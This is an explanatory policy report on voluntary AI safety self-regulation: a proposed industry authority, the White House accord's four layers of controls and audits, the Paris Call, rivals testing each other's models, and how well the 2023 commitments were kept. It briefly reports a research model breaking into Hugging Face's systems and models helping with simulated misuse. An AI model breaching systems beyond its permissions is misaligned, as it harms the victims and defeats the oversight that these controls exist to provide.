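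But FINRA gets its power from the law. A US brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI authority would have no government supervisor, and developers would not have to join. According to Stan, the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. It is also unclear which other developers it would cover.

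Expelling a developer would do little more than embarrass it unless someone outside the authority cared about membership. Nuclear utilities stay in their self-regulatory body partly because their insurer requires it. A government or large business customers could similarly refuse to buy AI systems from developers outside the authority.

Meta opposes the plan. The three founders had the highest grades for information sharing in the latest AI Safety Index, well ahead of Meta and xAI. If only the founders joined, the authority's reporting rules would apply to the companies that need them least.

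### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

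Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from accessing other systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
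- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work

The accord explicitly requires reporting only within each company. The board committee must "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", and from the auditors. The company doesn't have to tell the public, the government or other developers what the auditors found. If its model breaks into someone else's system, the company has failed at the first layer, but the accord doesn't require it to tell anyone outside. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could compare incidents at those meetings, but the quoted text doesn't require it.

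The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies are due to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
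| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. The authority meant to certify auditors may not exist by then either. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document doesn't identify the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. One company could give its auditor several weeks with an unreleased model, another could ask its auditor to read the company's policies, and both would have met the December deadline. Outside audits of procedures had no discernible effect on emissions in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

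The internal team may matter more than the auditor because its members see problems first, but they need enough authority to act on what they see. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord requires a company to "empower" its internal team, and a useful test is whether the team can stop an experiment that a senior executive wants to continue.

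Companies also have a legal reason to keep the audits narrow. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. In a similar future case, the victims' lawyers could use an auditor's earlier warning as evidence, just as they could use a report to SAFE.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, goes further on disclosure and applies to governments as well as companies. The table lists its main promises as worded in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

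| Subject | Exact words |
|---|---|
| Models | Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" |
| Test results | Signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" |
| Alerts in general | Signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" |
| Particular incidents | Signatories "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" in order to "share timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" |
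| A new body for sharing | Signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The wording is firmest on models and test results. Signatories also agreed to create a public repository for the results, which could hold safety tests and risk assessments from many developers in one format. This would be a new shared disclosure platform, but the text does not name a custodian or set a date.

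The wording on incidents is much weaker. Signatories commit to early warning in general, but for a particular incident they only recognise the value of arrangements for sharing information. A developer that took six months to tell anyone about a break-in by its model would violate the spirit of the declaration without clearly breaking any promise in it.

The declaration covers more kinds of event than the state laws. Besides serious incidents, it mentions "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. It also covers sharing between AI companies as well as with governments. Officials who want to add near misses to a reporting law could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already endorsed the idea.

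The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society organisations also signed. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

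The texts differ slightly too. The Dutch version and the French host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. None of the versions sets up a way to verify anything.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, though it remains open for signature. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, which asks for no disclosure outside the company. Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither.

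CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call has no effective means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made the same complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. He did not object to the content but said the call would never work without regulators to follow up.

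### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, a check that requires no regulator or auditor. In summer 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

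Both companies reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse, including questions about biological weapons. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

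A company can withhold a bad result more easily when it tests its own model than when a competitor runs the test and both have agreed to publish. The exercise also reduced the risk that a rival's inspectors would learn trade secrets, because sending questions to a released model reveals much less about how its developer trained it than visiting the developer's offices does.

But each company had designed its tests while working on its own models, so comparisons between the two companies' models were rough. The tests also came after the models' public release, and the companies could end the arrangement at any time.

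In September 2026 the developers were negotiating an agreement on testing each other's models. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether it covered models that a developer uses only internally. Tests limited to released models would have missed the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But giving a competitor access to such a prototype would reveal far more about a company's plans than sharing a released model would, and the company's lawyers would want to know what antitrust law allowed.

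The export controls on Fable 5, which came after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak to officials, may also make developers more cautious. A developer that lets a rival test its models will probably want rules on who else may hear the results, and how soon. If those rules are too strict, the public will learn nothing from the tests.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

American developers have made this kind of promise before. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and working towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.

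Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and used it to score all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. The low scores matter because a company that loses control of its weights cannot get them back.

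The scores measure public evidence, so a company with excellent security would still get a zero if it had published nothing about it. Several companies later described their security measures in response to questions for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which suggests they could have said something earlier, though some may have thought that describing their defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify.

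Vague wording can also let a company keep a promise without achieving much. In 2023 the companies agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Someone checking that autumn could have marked this promise as kept, although the Forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025.

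The White House accord is better in this respect, because its signatories have since agreed on deadlines for steps that a company either takes or doesn't, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge from outside, especially if the company publishes nothing about it. The Paris Call is closer to the 2023 commitments, since most of its promises have no deadline and several describe aims that a company could pursue for years.

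Companies may not keep a pledge even when the task is clear and carries little legal risk. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May 2026 to complete the OECD's questionnaire had done so six months later. Many of the others were start-ups with few staff, but the signatories of the White House accord could not blame a staff shortage if they failed to keep their commitments.

### Whether self-regulation is faster than law

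Supporters of self-regulation say companies can change their own rules as the technology changes, while legislatures cannot keep up. National Law Review warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, Duball reports.

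The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). It added that the accord leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord saved the time it takes to pass a bill, but it gave companies about as long to comply as California's SB 53 had. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and its first deadlines are also three months after signing. Unlike the accord, SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents to the state.

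The planned authority could make rules faster than FINRA, which usually has to publish a proposed rule, let people comment and wait for the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve it. Without a government supervisor, an AI authority could skip these steps and put a new rule on reporting jailbreaks into force within weeks. But smaller developers and the public would have no guaranteed chance to object before the rule took effect.

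Smaller developers are already suspicious of the plan. Two days before OpenAI confirmed it, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was "over who writes them". Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with its complaint because governments also took part and no group of competitors controls it.

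Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. A flat testing fee of $5 million a year, for example, would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 5 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. The authority could avoid this by charging in proportion to revenue, as FINRA largely does. It would be harder to stop the founders from writing standards that suit the tests they already run, or from certifying only auditors they already work with. Independent directors and published reasons for each decision would help with both.

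Meta's opposition complicates the claim that the authority would simply protect established companies, since Meta is one of them. Meta may expect the founders to have more say than it would, or it may object to outside rules in general. Either way, the authority will struggle to claim that it speaks for the industry if it cannot persuade Meta to join.

Critics also worry that voluntary promises give politicians a reason to put off legislation. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for a federal law that President Trump still opposes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

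The 2023 commitments give this worry some support. Companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and more than three years later there is still no comprehensive federal law. But Congress has failed to agree on AI for many other reasons, so the commitments may have made little difference. California, New York and the EU passed their laws after companies made the commitments, and the White House accord does not replace them.

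Voluntary commitments can make a law easier to pass. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A company that already pays for an outside auditor has less reason to oppose a bill that requires one, and some reason to support it if competitors that did not sign, such as Amazon and Microsoft, would have to pay too. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start". Legislators could build on the accord by requiring companies to give regulators the audit reports that, under its terms, only their own boards will see.
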